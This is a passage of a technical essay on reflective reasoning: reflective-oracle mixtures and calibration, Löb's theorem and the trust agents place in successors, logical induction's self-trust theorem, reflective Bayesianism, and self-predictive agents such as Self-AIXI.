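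Bauwens and Kuznetsov also answer a question the 2011 paper raised about the speed of learning. They show that the probabilities the rescaled mixture gives to wrong even-numbered bits can add up to infinity, though very slowly. The sum of their squares is always finite, but the bound they prove roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the program for the pattern. For labelling tasks with a limit on the classifier's running time, the bound grows only roughly as the cube of the program's length.

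To illustrate the infinite sum, they imagine a person who watches the sun rise each day and also receives a bit from an unexplained black box. The person's probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow shrinks to zero. But for some series of bits, which no program can generate, it shrinks so slowly that the daily probabilities of a sunrise multiply to zero, as if a failure were certain someday.

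### Completing a partial rule

Kusum completes the repetition rule by copying the mixture's own forecasts for the odd-numbered bits. The resulting hypothesis isn't in Solomonoff's mixture, but it is in the reflective mixture, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle.

More generally, a hypothesis belongs to the reflective mixture's class if a program can calculate its forecasts from approximations to the mixture's forecasts. To prove this, Kusum runs the program and uses the oracle to supply the approximations. The oracle sometimes answers at random, so approximating the same forecast twice could give slightly different results. The program therefore stores each approximation and reuses it whenever it needs the same forecast to the same accuracy.

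Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that turns the mixture's forecasts into those of hypothesis h. Kusum proves that for every sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−(K + C) × h(x)

where ξ is the reflective mixture and C is a constant that is the same for every h. This is dominance again, so h can beat the mixture by at most K + C bits of log loss in total. K measures only the changes that h makes to the mixture's forecasts. The length of the mixture's own procedure affects only C.

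With the repetition rule, the mixture and the hypothesis have the same loss on every odd-numbered bit. The hypothesis has no loss on the even-numbered bits, so the mixture's total loss on them is at most K + C bits, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. If K + C were 50, the mixture could give the correct repeat a probability of 1/2 or less at most 50 times, and 0.9 or less at most 328 times. The probabilities it gave to wrong even-numbered bits would add up to less than 35, whereas for the rescaled ordinary mixture that sum can be infinite.

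A small example shows how the weights change. Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of 0.01, and a fair coin has the other 0.99.

| Pairs seen | Weight of the hypothesis | Forecast that the next odd-numbered bit is 1 | Forecast that the next even-numbered bit is a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.5 | 0.956 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.99995 |

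On odd-numbered bits, the hypothesis copies the mixture, so both give the fair coin's forecast and the weights don't change. On even-numbered bits, each correct repeat doubles the hypothesis's weight relative to the coin's. A hypothesis that copied the mixture on every bit would keep a weight of 0.01 forever.

Copying is useful here because it separates the rule's accuracy from the accuracy of the hypothesis's other predictions. If the hypothesis treated the odd-numbered bits as coin tosses instead, it would lose weight to any program that predicted those bits better, even though the rule was never wrong.

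### Rules that give a range

A rule can also limit a probability without fixing it. Suppose a sensor reports a series of bits, but 20% of the time it reports a coin toss instead of the true reading. Whatever it is measuring, the probability that it reports a 1 is between 0.1 and 0.9.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) studies partial descriptions of this kind. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that also contains every weighted average of its members. Kosoy constructs a forecaster whose predictions converge to every model on a given list that the real process satisfies, even if the process reacts to the forecasts. Like a betting market, the forecaster sets its probabilities so that a large collection of gamblers, taken together, can't make a profit. The collection includes gamblers who would profit if the forecasts kept violating a model that was true.

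Kusum shows that the reflective mixture learns many incomplete models without being designed to do so. Each model consists of computable lower and upper bounds, for every history, on the probability that the next bit is 1. For the sensor, the bounds are always 0.1 and 0.9. For the repetition rule, both bounds equal the previous bit when the next bit is even-numbered, and they are 0 and 1 when it is odd-numbered.

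Let d be the distance between the mixture's forecast and the permitted range, with d = 0 if the forecast is inside the range. For every process that obeys the bounds, computable or not,

expected total of d² ≤ (K + C) × ln 2 / 2

where K is now the length of the shortest program that calculates both bounds. If K + C is 50, the right-hand side is about 17.3. The expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is then at most about 1,730 over the whole infinite sequence. Because the expected total is finite, d shrinks to zero with probability 1.

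The proof uses a hypothesis that copies the mixture's forecast when that forecast is within the range and otherwise predicts the nearest bound. For example, if the range is 0.2 to 0.6 and the mixture forecasts 0.9, the hypothesis predicts 0.6. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so it can beat the mixture by at most K + C bits on any sequence.

Kusum then shows that each move improves the expected score. If the true probability is 0.6, replacing 0.9 with 0.6 saves 0.45 bits of log loss on average. If the true probability is 0.5, it saves 0.71 bits, because 0.9 was an even worse forecast. Pinsker's inequality, which relates log loss to differences in probability, implies that the expected saving is always at least 2d² / ln 2 bits, or 0.26 bits in this example. The savings can't total more than K + C bits, so the expected total of d² can't exceed (K + C) × ln 2 / 2.

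We can apply the theorem to any single sequence that follows the repetition rule by treating the sequence as a process that produces it with probability 1. The bounds also cover random patterns. If each even-numbered bit repeats the one before with probability 0.8, the mixture's forecast for a repeat approaches 0.8 with probability 1, however the odd-numbered bits arise. Lattimore and colleagues asked in 2011 whether the rescaled ordinary mixture learns random patterns like this. Kusum's proof requires hypotheses that can use the mixture's own forecasts, so it doesn't apply to that mixture. The question remains open, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov's results cover only patterns that fix the bits completely.

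Kusum extends the theorem to claims about several bits at once, such as "there is at least a 95% chance that one of the next three bits is a 1". The hypothesis then adjusts the mixture's probabilities for the eight possible blocks of three bits. A single hypothesis's blocks can't overlap, so covering every position takes three hypotheses, with blocks starting at the first, second and third bits. This makes the bound roughly three times as large.

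### Forecasts that match frequencies

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 0.7 occur. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesians are certain to be calibrated if the data follow their own probability distribution. The real data may not follow it, but Kusum proves a form of calibration for the reflective mixture that holds on every sequence.

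The proof uses hypotheses that shift the mixture's forecasts slightly. If the mixture gives 1 a probability of p, a hypothesis multiplies that probability by 1 + y(1 − p) and the probability of 0 by 1 − yp, where y is a fixed number between −1/2 and 1/2. With p = 0.7 and y = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.805 for 1 and 0.195 for 0.

Suppose the mixture often forecasts 0.7, but 90% of those bits turn out to be 1s. The shifted forecast then reduces log loss by an average of about 0.12 bits per forecast. If the hypothesis can beat the mixture by at most 50 bits, this can go on for only about 420 forecasts. If 75% of the bits are 1s, y = 0.5 is too large and slightly increases the loss, but y = 0.1 reduces it by about 0.006 bits per forecast. For any lasting error, however small, some value of y would let the hypothesis beat the mixture by an unlimited number of bits, which dominance rules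 out. A negative y corrects forecasts that are too high.

We can also think of the hypothesis as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at the mixture's odds. The gambler's money always equals the probability the hypothesis gives the data divided by the probability the mixture gives it, so dominance limits how rich the gambler can become. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, uses the same calculation to design a forecaster. The forecaster sees the gambler's strategy for the next round and chooses a probability at which the gambler can't gain. If the gambler would bet on 1 at low probabilities and on 0 at high ones, there is a probability in between at which the gambler bets nothing. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys such methods, which forecast by correcting past errors. The reflective mixture limits the gambler's winnings without searching for a safe probability,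 because the gambler's strategy is already one of its hypotheses.

Forecasts can be useless even if their errors cancel out overall. For example, Vovk and colleagues describe a forecaster that predicts 1 with certainty if its past forecasts have been too low in total, and 0 with certainty if they have been too high. Its total error never exceeds 1. Kusum's hypotheses therefore shift only forecasts within a chosen range, such as 0.65 to 0.75. The shift shrinks to zero at the ends of the range, because a program that can only approximate a forecast can't always determine which side of a sharp boundary the forecast is on.

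The gradual shift also explains how the result can hold against an adversary. Dawid considered a diagonal sequence like Putnam's, on which every forecast below 1/2 is too low and every other forecast is too high. The reflective mixture's forecasts approach 1/2 on this sequence, as Solomonoff's do against Dai's adversary. About half the bits are 1s in the long run, so these forecasts are right on average, even though sharply separating the forecasts below 1/2 from the rest would reveal the pattern.

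*Logical Induction* (2016) proves related results for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The reasoner may wait a long time to learn whether a statement is true, but the theorem that guarantees convergence requires feedback within a suitable time. In Kusum's setting, each bit arrives before the next forecast.

### From the forecasts back to the hypotheses

These proofs rely on the fact that the reflective mixture's class contains every hypothesis a program can compute from the mixture's forecasts. Kusum also asks whether the class contains only such hypotheses.

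Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this. Kusum shows that for any predictor that never gives a finite string probability 0, another probability distribution gives every string between half and twice the predictor's probability but can't be computed from the predictor's forecasts. The new distribution hides an uncomputable series of bits in its forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After the nth history, it doubles the predictor's odds of a 1 if the nth hidden bit is 1 and halves them if the bit is 0. Each history ends with the first 0 in the data, so at most one of these changes affects any sequence. If a program could compute the new distribution from the predictor's forecasts, comparing the two would reveal the hidden bits. However, the new distribution may be outside the reflective mixture's class, so this doesn't answer the question.

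Forecasts after the same histories can also store useful information. Kusum numbers every pair of a hypothesis and a history, and modifies the reflective mixture so that its forecast after the nth history in the list is 1/3 + q/3, where q is the nth pair's forecast. If q is 0.6, the modified mixture forecasts 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers q. On any sequence, only the forecast after the first 0 can differ from the original mixture's, so the total log loss is at most 1.6 bits higher.

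A program can compute every hypothesis in the class from the modified mixture's forecasts, although the program may need forecasts for histories that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the standard reflective mixture's forecasts are also enough to do this, and whether any predictor in the class dominates all the hypotheses without making it possible to compute them.

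## Can a reasoner accept in advance what its own later reasoning will conclude?

A reasoner with a reflective oracle can learn what its own procedure will forecast, however long the calculation would take. A reasoner without one may have to commit to an answer before it has finished reasoning. Suppose a program has an hour to answer a question, but would give a better answer after a year. It can't simulate the longer run in that hour, because the simulation would also take about a year. Can it still decide now to trust whatever answer the longer run produces?

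If the later answer depends on new observations, a reasoner that follows Bayes' theorem already trusts it in advance, because its present probability always equals the weighted average of the probabilities it expects to have after the next observation. In the drawer of coins example, the reasoner gives the bent coin a probability of 0.4 before the first toss. It expects heads with probability 0.6, which would raise the bent coin's probability to 0.5, and tails with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0.25. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, the bent coin's present probability.

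A year of pure thinking brings no observations, so it reduces only logical uncertainty, which standard probability theory doesn't allow for. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

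### Trusting one's own proofs

Proofs should be the easiest kind of later reasoning to trust. A reasoner might accept a statement only when it can prove it in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. To trust its later proofs in advance, it would need to accept that, for every statement X, if it proves X, then X is true.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system can't have this rule for its own proofs if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Löb's theorem states that if such a system proves "if this system proves X, then X", it also proves X. A system that proved the rule for every X would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1.

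The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Writing □X for "the system proves X", L says that if the system proves L, then X is true:

L ↔ (□L → X)

Suppose the system accepts the rule for X, which is □X → X. It can then reason as follows:

1. If □L, then the system proves L, so it also proves what L says, □L → X.
2. The system can check its own proofs. If it proves L, it also proves □L.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of X. So □L → □X.
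4. The rule turns □X into X. So □L → X.
5. This is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
6. Since it has proved L, it can also prove □L, and step 4 gives X.

Nothing in the argument depends on what X says.

The system can still accept each proof it has checked. Peano arithmetic proves that 104,729 is prime by trying all possible divisors. It therefore also proves "if Peano arithmetic proves that 104,729 is prime, then 104,729 is prime", because an if-then statement is true whenever its second half is.

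The number 104,731 is different because it equals 11 × 9,521. Peano arithmetic can't prove "if Peano arithmetic proves that 104,731 is prime, then it is prime". It already proves that the number isn't prime, so proving this statement would let it prove that it never proves the opposite. That would amount to proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't do so. Löb's theorem therefore leaves the rule available only for statements that the system can prove without it.

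Limiting the length of proofs avoids the problem. For any fixed length, such as a million symbols, the system can prove that if X has a proof no longer than that, X is true. But the direct way to prove this is to go through every possible proof up to that length, which is far more work than checking the one proof the later reasoner found.

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the consequences for agents that design their own successors. An agent "tiles" if it produces successors that share its important properties. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Tiling Agents*, if all the agents use the same axioms, trusting a successor means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true. Löb's theorem prevents such a proof, and this difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

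An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. If we add to Peano arithmetic the rule that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, an agent that uses the enlarged system can accept all the proofs of the original one, though not all the proofs of the enlarged one. We can then add a similar rule for the enlarged system, and repeat this as often as we like. An agent that starts with five such additions can trust a successor with four, which can trust one with three. After five generations, the successor uses only Peano arithmetic and can't trust another agent like itself.

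*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a further requirement, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle in the 2013 work. A satisfactory account of trust must allow for a successor whose decisions the first agent can't predict, so the agent must base its trust on the successor's general properties. The program with one hour to answer is in the same position, because it knows how its longer run will reason but not what that run will conclude.

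### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. One place where the proof fails is step 3, which combines proofs of □L and □L → X into a proof of X. Suppose we replace "the system proves" with "the reasoner gives a probability of at least 0.9". If □L and □L → X each have a probability of 0.9, the laws of probability guarantee only that X has a probability of at least 0.8, which is below the threshold.

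A reasoner that assigns probabilities still has to deal with sentences about itself. A strong enough formal system can't define truth for its own sentences. This is Tarski's theorem, which Dai used in his argument about the aliens' device. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replace truth with probability. The result came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

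Their reasoner knows its own probabilities approximately. For every sentence X and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(X) < b, then P("a < P(X) < b") = 1

Let S be the sentence "the reasoner's probability for S is below 1/2", and write P(S) for that probability. If P(S) were 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P(S) is below 1/2, which is what S says, so P(S) would have to be 1. If P(S) were 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that S is false, so P(S) would have to be 0. The only consistent value is 1/2. The reasoner then knows P(S) to any accuracy we choose, but not exactly. It is certain that P(S) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits on either side of 1/2, but it gives probability 1/2 to the claim that P(S) is below 1/2.

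A reflective oracle handles a hostile program in much the same way, and the existence proofs are similar. Christiano and his co-authors use a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Their principle concerns only the reasoner's present probabilities, so a reasoner could satisfy it and still distrust its later probabilities.

### An honest speaker who lists theorems

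Computable probabilities run into a different obstacle, which Demski described in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). A listener hears a series of statements from a speaker, who decides which facts to mention. Demski argues that a Bayesian listener can't meet all of these conditions at once:

- It has a rich hypothesis space, which means that for any set of statements a program can list, it gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
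- It believes the speaker is honest, so P(X | the speaker says X) = 1.
- Its beliefs are minimally consistent, so P(X) + P(not X) is never more than 1.
- Its beliefs are computable.

A program can list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, so a listener with a rich hypothesis space gives some weight to the hypothesis that the speaker is reciting such a list. If the speaker's statements keep matching the list, this weight can rise above 1/2 after finitely many statements. Suppose it has reached 0.6.

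For any theorem X, the listener gives a probability of at least 0.6 to the speaker eventually saying X, and it is certain that X is true if the speaker says it. The listener's probability for X must therefore already be at least 0.6, even if the speaker won't say X for a billion years. If Peano arithmetic disproves a sentence, the sentence's negation is a theorem and has a probability of at least 0.6, so minimal consistency limits the sentence itself to at most 0.4.

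The listener's probabilities therefore separate every theorem from every statement that Peano arithmetic can refute, and no program can do that. If a program could compute these probabilities, we could write a program D that approximates the listener's probability for "D prints 0" to within 0.05, prints 1 if the result is above 0.5, and prints 0 otherwise. If D prints 0, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, because a proof can trace D's steps. The probability is then at least 0.6 and the approximation at least 0.55, so D would have printed 1. If D prints 1, Peano arithmetic refutes "D prints 0" in the same way. The probability is then at most 0.4 and the approximation at most 0.45, so D would have printed 0.

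Demski labels the result a theorem or conjecture and only sketches the proof, leaving the formal details open. But the contradiction is hard to avoid if we accept the stated conditions.

The listener can easily predict this speaker's next theorem, because the theorems come in a fixed order that a short program can reproduce. But the listener's probability for X depends on whether the speaker will ever say X, and however long the speaker has gone without saying it, X could still come later. A reasoner can therefore predict every statement an honest source makes, one after another, and still be unable to believe in advance everything the source will say.

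The speaker could also be the reasoner's own later self, reporting what it has proved. The reasoner may be fairly sure that, with unlimited time, it would find every theorem and make no mistakes. But if its beliefs are computable and minimally consistent, it can't give every theorem the probability this confidence implies.

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski, considers a more everyday case. News sources belong to two camps, and a listener doesn't know how reliable each source is. If one camp persuades the listener, it finds most of that camp's sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. The listener can't rate the sources one at a time, because its opinion of each depends on its opinion of the others. With 20 sources, each either reliable or unreliable, there are about a million combinations. The probabilities are computable, but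 the work soon becomes impractical as sources are added if the listener has to consider every combination.

A reasoner can escape Demski's result by giving up one of the conditions. A forecaster like Solomonoff's mixture assigns probabilities only to what the speaker will say, not to whether it is true, so the condition about honesty doesn't apply to it. A logical inductor, the reasoner that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues construct in *Logical Induction*, assigns computable probabilities to mathematical statements, but it gives up consistency at any particular time and achieves it only in the limit.

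### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor's probabilities are the prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor sets new prices every day and must buy or sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow proof-generating process adds theorems to a public list.

The traders in the market are programs that take the day's number and the prices so far as input, then place orders. A trader's computing time on day n must be at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Until all shares have paid out, we value a trader's holdings under each assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market.

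For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day 100, the trader has risked at most about $50. It then gains 50 cents on every share, including those it buys later, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor must raise the price towards $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the traders, gives each a budget, and merges them into a single trader, giving less weight to those later in the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain no more than 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The merged trader's total gain therefore stays below $1. If any trader in the list could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so none of them can.

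The merged trader resembles a Bayesian mixture, but each hypothesis in a mixture has to forecast all the data, whereas each member of the merged trader only has to detect one kind of mistake. If the prices of X and "not X" add up to 80 cents, a trader can buy both for a certain profit of 20 cents without knowing what X means.

The traders see the prices before they trade, and the prices depend on the trades, so a similar regress arises in the market. If traders could buy a share in "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to change continuously with the prices. Continuity guarantees a balancing price, as it does in defensive forecasting.

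This criterion forces prices to rise before the proofs are published. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs but always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Statement n is the claim that its output for input n is one of these numbers. Someone can prove each statement by running the program, but the proof may appear long after day n. A trader that bought these shares whenever they were cheap would profit each time a proof appeared. The price of statement n on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, however slow the program is.

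Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Ramanujan's claims after verifying enough of them, even when he couldn't prove the later ones. The inductor can likewise learn to trust a source of statements without a proof that the source is reliable, as long as the statements can be generated efficiently and are all theorems.

### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor can also set prices for statements about its own later prices. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be a series of statements that a program can write down quickly. Let P_n be the inductor's probabilities on day n, E_n its expectations on that day, and f(n) some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

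P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)]

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The price on day n approaches the price the inductor expects on day f(n). If it gives a probability of 0.2 to a later price of 0.96 and a probability of 0.8 to a later price of 0.135, today's price should be about 0.3. This extends the calculation for the drawer of coins to a reasoner that only thinks for longer.

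Matching the average isn't enough for trust, however. A reasoner could expect the right average and still regard its occasional high prices as mistakes. The self-trust theorem rules this out. For probabilities p_n that the inductor's prices can determine,

E_n[1(φ_n) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n × E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)]

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is an indicator with a gradual edge: it is 0 if the later price is at most p_n, rises in a straight line just above p_n, and then stays at 1. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right side, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by the expected value of Ind gives a rougher version that is easier to read:

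P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

In the example, let p be 0.95, and let the indicator reach 1 by 0.96. The expected value of the indicator is 0.2, so the right side of the theorem is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. Of the 0.3 probability that the inductor now gives φ, at least about 0.19 must belong to cases in which φ is true and the later price is high. If the inductor learned that its later price would be 0.96, it would raise its present price from 0.3 to at least about 0.95. The theorem has the same form as Total Trust, the threshold condition for deferring to an expert.

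The gradual edge is needed because of statements such as "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". This statement is false if the later price is 0.5 or more, so a theorem with a sharp threshold would require the inductor to adopt a price even when that price makes the statement false. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor gives the statement a very low probability given that the later price will be exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5.

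Suppose each day's statement says that the inductor's price for it that day is below 80 cents. The inductor's prices for these statements approach 80 cents and stay so close that no trader can profit from guessing which side they will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident the person is that "you will assign less than 80% to this claim at 10 a.m. tomorrow". Confidence of 80% or more would make the claim false and anything lower would make it true, so the person's confidence ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell what the scanner will show.

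### What becomes of Löb's theorem?

The inductor still can't do what Löb's theorem forbids, but it can come close. Suppose its published theorems come from Peano arithmetic, and let g be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor assigns some probability to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in g(n) or fewer symbols. That probability approaches 1 as n grows. If a program tries a new way of finding a contradiction every day, the inductor learns to expect each attempt to fail.

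If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the claim that it contains no contradiction of any length. A logical inductor's price for an undecided statement always settles strictly between $0 and $1, so the inductor remains unsure of this claim even though it is nearly certain that each bounded search will find no contradiction. Similarly, when a program never stops, the inductor learns not to expect it to stop within any computable number of steps, but does not become certain that it will run forever.

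An inductor for Peano arithmetic also comes to trust finite searches in systems stronger than its own axioms, such as the usual axioms of set theory, if those systems are consistent. If a program can quickly name a series of inconsistent systems, the inductor learns to distrust them in time, even if the shortest contradictions are very long, so it isn't just trusting every system until someone finds a contradiction.

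### How long the reasoner must wait

All these guarantees say that an inductor's errors on a series of statements shrink to zero in the limit, but they don't bound how long the errors take to become small. An inductor could distrust its later prices completely for the first billion days and still satisfy the self-trust theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a program with one hour to answer a single question will trust its later reasoning.

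Better analysis couldn't fully remove this limitation, because no program can calculate, for every statement and margin, a day after which the statement's price stays within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. If a program could calculate these waiting times, we could determine whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a price after the corresponding day that is below $1 by more than that margin. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. But no program can determine whether every statement is provable.

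The algorithm is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical, and it cannot focus on a question that someone needs answered. They suggest that another program could consult an inductor to learn which mathematical facts are likely to be related, and occasionally decide to train the inductor for longer, but they call this speculative.

We can represent each bit of the observations by a statement that the axioms leave undecided. With unlimited time, the inductor's prices for strings of these bits converge to probabilities that dominate Solomonoff's mixture, but the mixture doesn't dominate them. No program can calculate these limiting probabilities, but a program can calculate the prices on any given day, and no real reasoner would get further than that.

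### Following a prior and believing it best

The self-trust theorem concerns a reasoner's opinion of its later self. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski asks a related question about a Bayesian's opinion of its own method. He distinguishes a simple Bayesian, which follows the laws of probability and updates by Bayes' theorem, from a reflective Bayesian, which also believes that this is the right way to reason. He compares reflective Bayesians to mathematicians who use set theory. The axioms can't prove their own consistency, but the mathematicians believe in it, since they would stop using axioms they seriously doubted.

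The easiest way to endorse a prior is to believe it is the best one available. A reasoner can believe this of its own prior because, by its own probabilities, any other forecast it could write down has a higher expected log loss. If it thought a different distribution was better, it would already have adopted that one.

However, the argument covers only forecasts that the reasoner can write down. Suppose the question is the last digit of the smallest prime factor of a very large number that isn't divisible by 2 or 5. The digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. A reasoner that hasn't factored the number might give each digit a probability of 1/4, and would expect a log loss of 2 bits. It may also know of a reliable factoring program, whose answer would have a log loss of nearly zero. The reasoner has good reason to prefer the program's forecast to its own, even though it doesn't know what that forecast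 is.

Adopting the program's answer would change the reasoner's beliefs without any new observation of the world, so Demski calls this a non-Bayesian update. A reflective Bayesian could object that knowledge comes only from observation, not from thinking. Demski sees no way to justify this view unless the reasoner has unlimited computing power, in which case it would already have factored the number.

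A reasoner might instead trust its prior because one of its hypotheses is true, or at least better than the rest. Demski's counterexample is a Bayesian with two hypotheses about a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so ten more heads than tails make the odds 1,024 to 1. The lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, and it tends to get larger between switches. The Bayesian therefore spends most of its time almost certain of one wrong hypothesis before switching to the other.

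Over 10,000 tosses, this Bayesian typically loses about 800 bits more than someone who forecasts 1/2 every time. It would have forecast 1/2 every time too if it had ignored the data and kept its two hypotheses at equal weight. This doesn't break the log-loss bound, because both hypotheses also do badly. Demski argues that a simple Bayesian can recognise that such cases are possible, and so may prefer an update that Bayes' theorem doesn't allow, such as adding a fair coin to its hypotheses. A reflective Bayesian who assumes that some hypothesis must be best has ruled out such cases in advance.

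Demski expects limited reasoners to prefer better-informed priors, including priors they can reach by thinking longer. So someone who endorses Bayesian reasoning today may have reason to want their later self to reason from a different prior.

Demski and colleagues try to state when an agent would trust its later self, meaning that it wouldn't prefer to modify that self. One of their assumptions, "Faith in Joint Argmax", is that the agent expects "whatever turns out to be the best choice later" to do at least as well as any choice it could name now. An agent that can calculate everything would satisfy this automatically, but a limited agent might misjudge what its later self will consider best, and expect to do better by fixing the choice in advance.

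*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, allows for such an error. If the assumption can fail by at most some amount of value, say 0.1 units, the agent may expect to gain from modifying its later self, but no more than that amount. The error must still shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every later decision the agent could modify, or the agent will always have some reason to overrule its later self.

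## What changes when the reasoner also acts?

A reasoner that acts is an agent, and an agent can forecast its own next action. This differs from forecasting anything else, such as rain, because the agent can make the forecast come true. If it is choosing between tea and coffee, it can make either forecast true by choosing that drink.

Forecasts of later actions also affect earlier actions. Someone who expects to eat a whole packet of biscuits tonight may decide not to buy it, and then never finds out whether they would have eaten it all.

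### Planning an action instead of predicting it

AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to planning. It predicts observations and rewards with a mixture over programs and picks the plan with the highest expected total reward. The programs take AIXI's actions as input, so AIXI plans its actions rather than predicting them.

This causes trouble when something interferes with the actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose cleaning a room earns 10 points, but half the time the radiation makes the robot wreck the equipment, which loses 30. AIXI plans to enter and clean, so it values entering at 10. After an accident, its record shows the action "wreck" followed by a penalty, from which it learns only that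 wrecking is a bad idea. So it enters again, still planning to clean.

An agent that forecasts its own actions would learn that it wrecks the equipment on half its visits. It would value entering at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10 and stay out. Wyeth and Hutter had earlier worked on a different fix. In that version, AIXI recalculates at every step what it had meant to do in the past, so that it can treat any mismatch with what it actually did as a fact about its surroundings.

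### An agent that predicts its own choices

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of AIXI's planning with prediction. Self-AIXI uses a mixture over environments to predict observations and rewards, and a separate mixture over policies (rules for choosing actions) to predict its own actions. The policy mixture learns from the agent's past actions.

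Given a history h, Self-AIXI takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = expected total reward if it does a now and later acts as its policy mixture predicts

It therefore optimises only the present action. AIXI would also assume the best possible choice at every later step.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still carry out long plans. Suppose it can take a safe job worth 7 points or start a two-part job that gives 10 points if finished and none otherwise. It estimates the probability that it would finish using Laplace's rule, which starts at 1/2. The two-part job then has an expected value of 5, so the agent takes the safe one. But on some days it finds a two-part job with the first part already done, and it finishes the job because stopping would earn nothing. After two such days, its estimate is 3/4 and the expected value is 7.5, so it begins to start two-part jobs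 itself.

The agent's forecast of its own actions already reflects one step of planning, and the agent adds another step on top. Repeating this can in effect let the agent plan further ahead. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a similar method, training a network to predict the moves that its own search recommends. Catt and colleagues compared small practical versions of the self-predicting and planning agents. The self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

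Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's mixture includes its own policy, which gives it a grain of truth about itself. They leave open which classes of policies satisfy this assumption. Reflective oracles provide such a class, because a program that consults a reflective oracle can carry out the agent's policy.

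The other assumption concerns actions the agent doesn't take. Catt and colleagues call it "sensible off-policy", and Wyeth calls it "reasonable off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the best total reward it could expect minus the total it predicts for itself. On average, the shortfall after the worst single action must not be much larger than the shortfall after the action the agent takes. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the ratio of the two must be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objected that the assumption is inscrutable and "essentially assumes the conclusion".

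### Sink or swim

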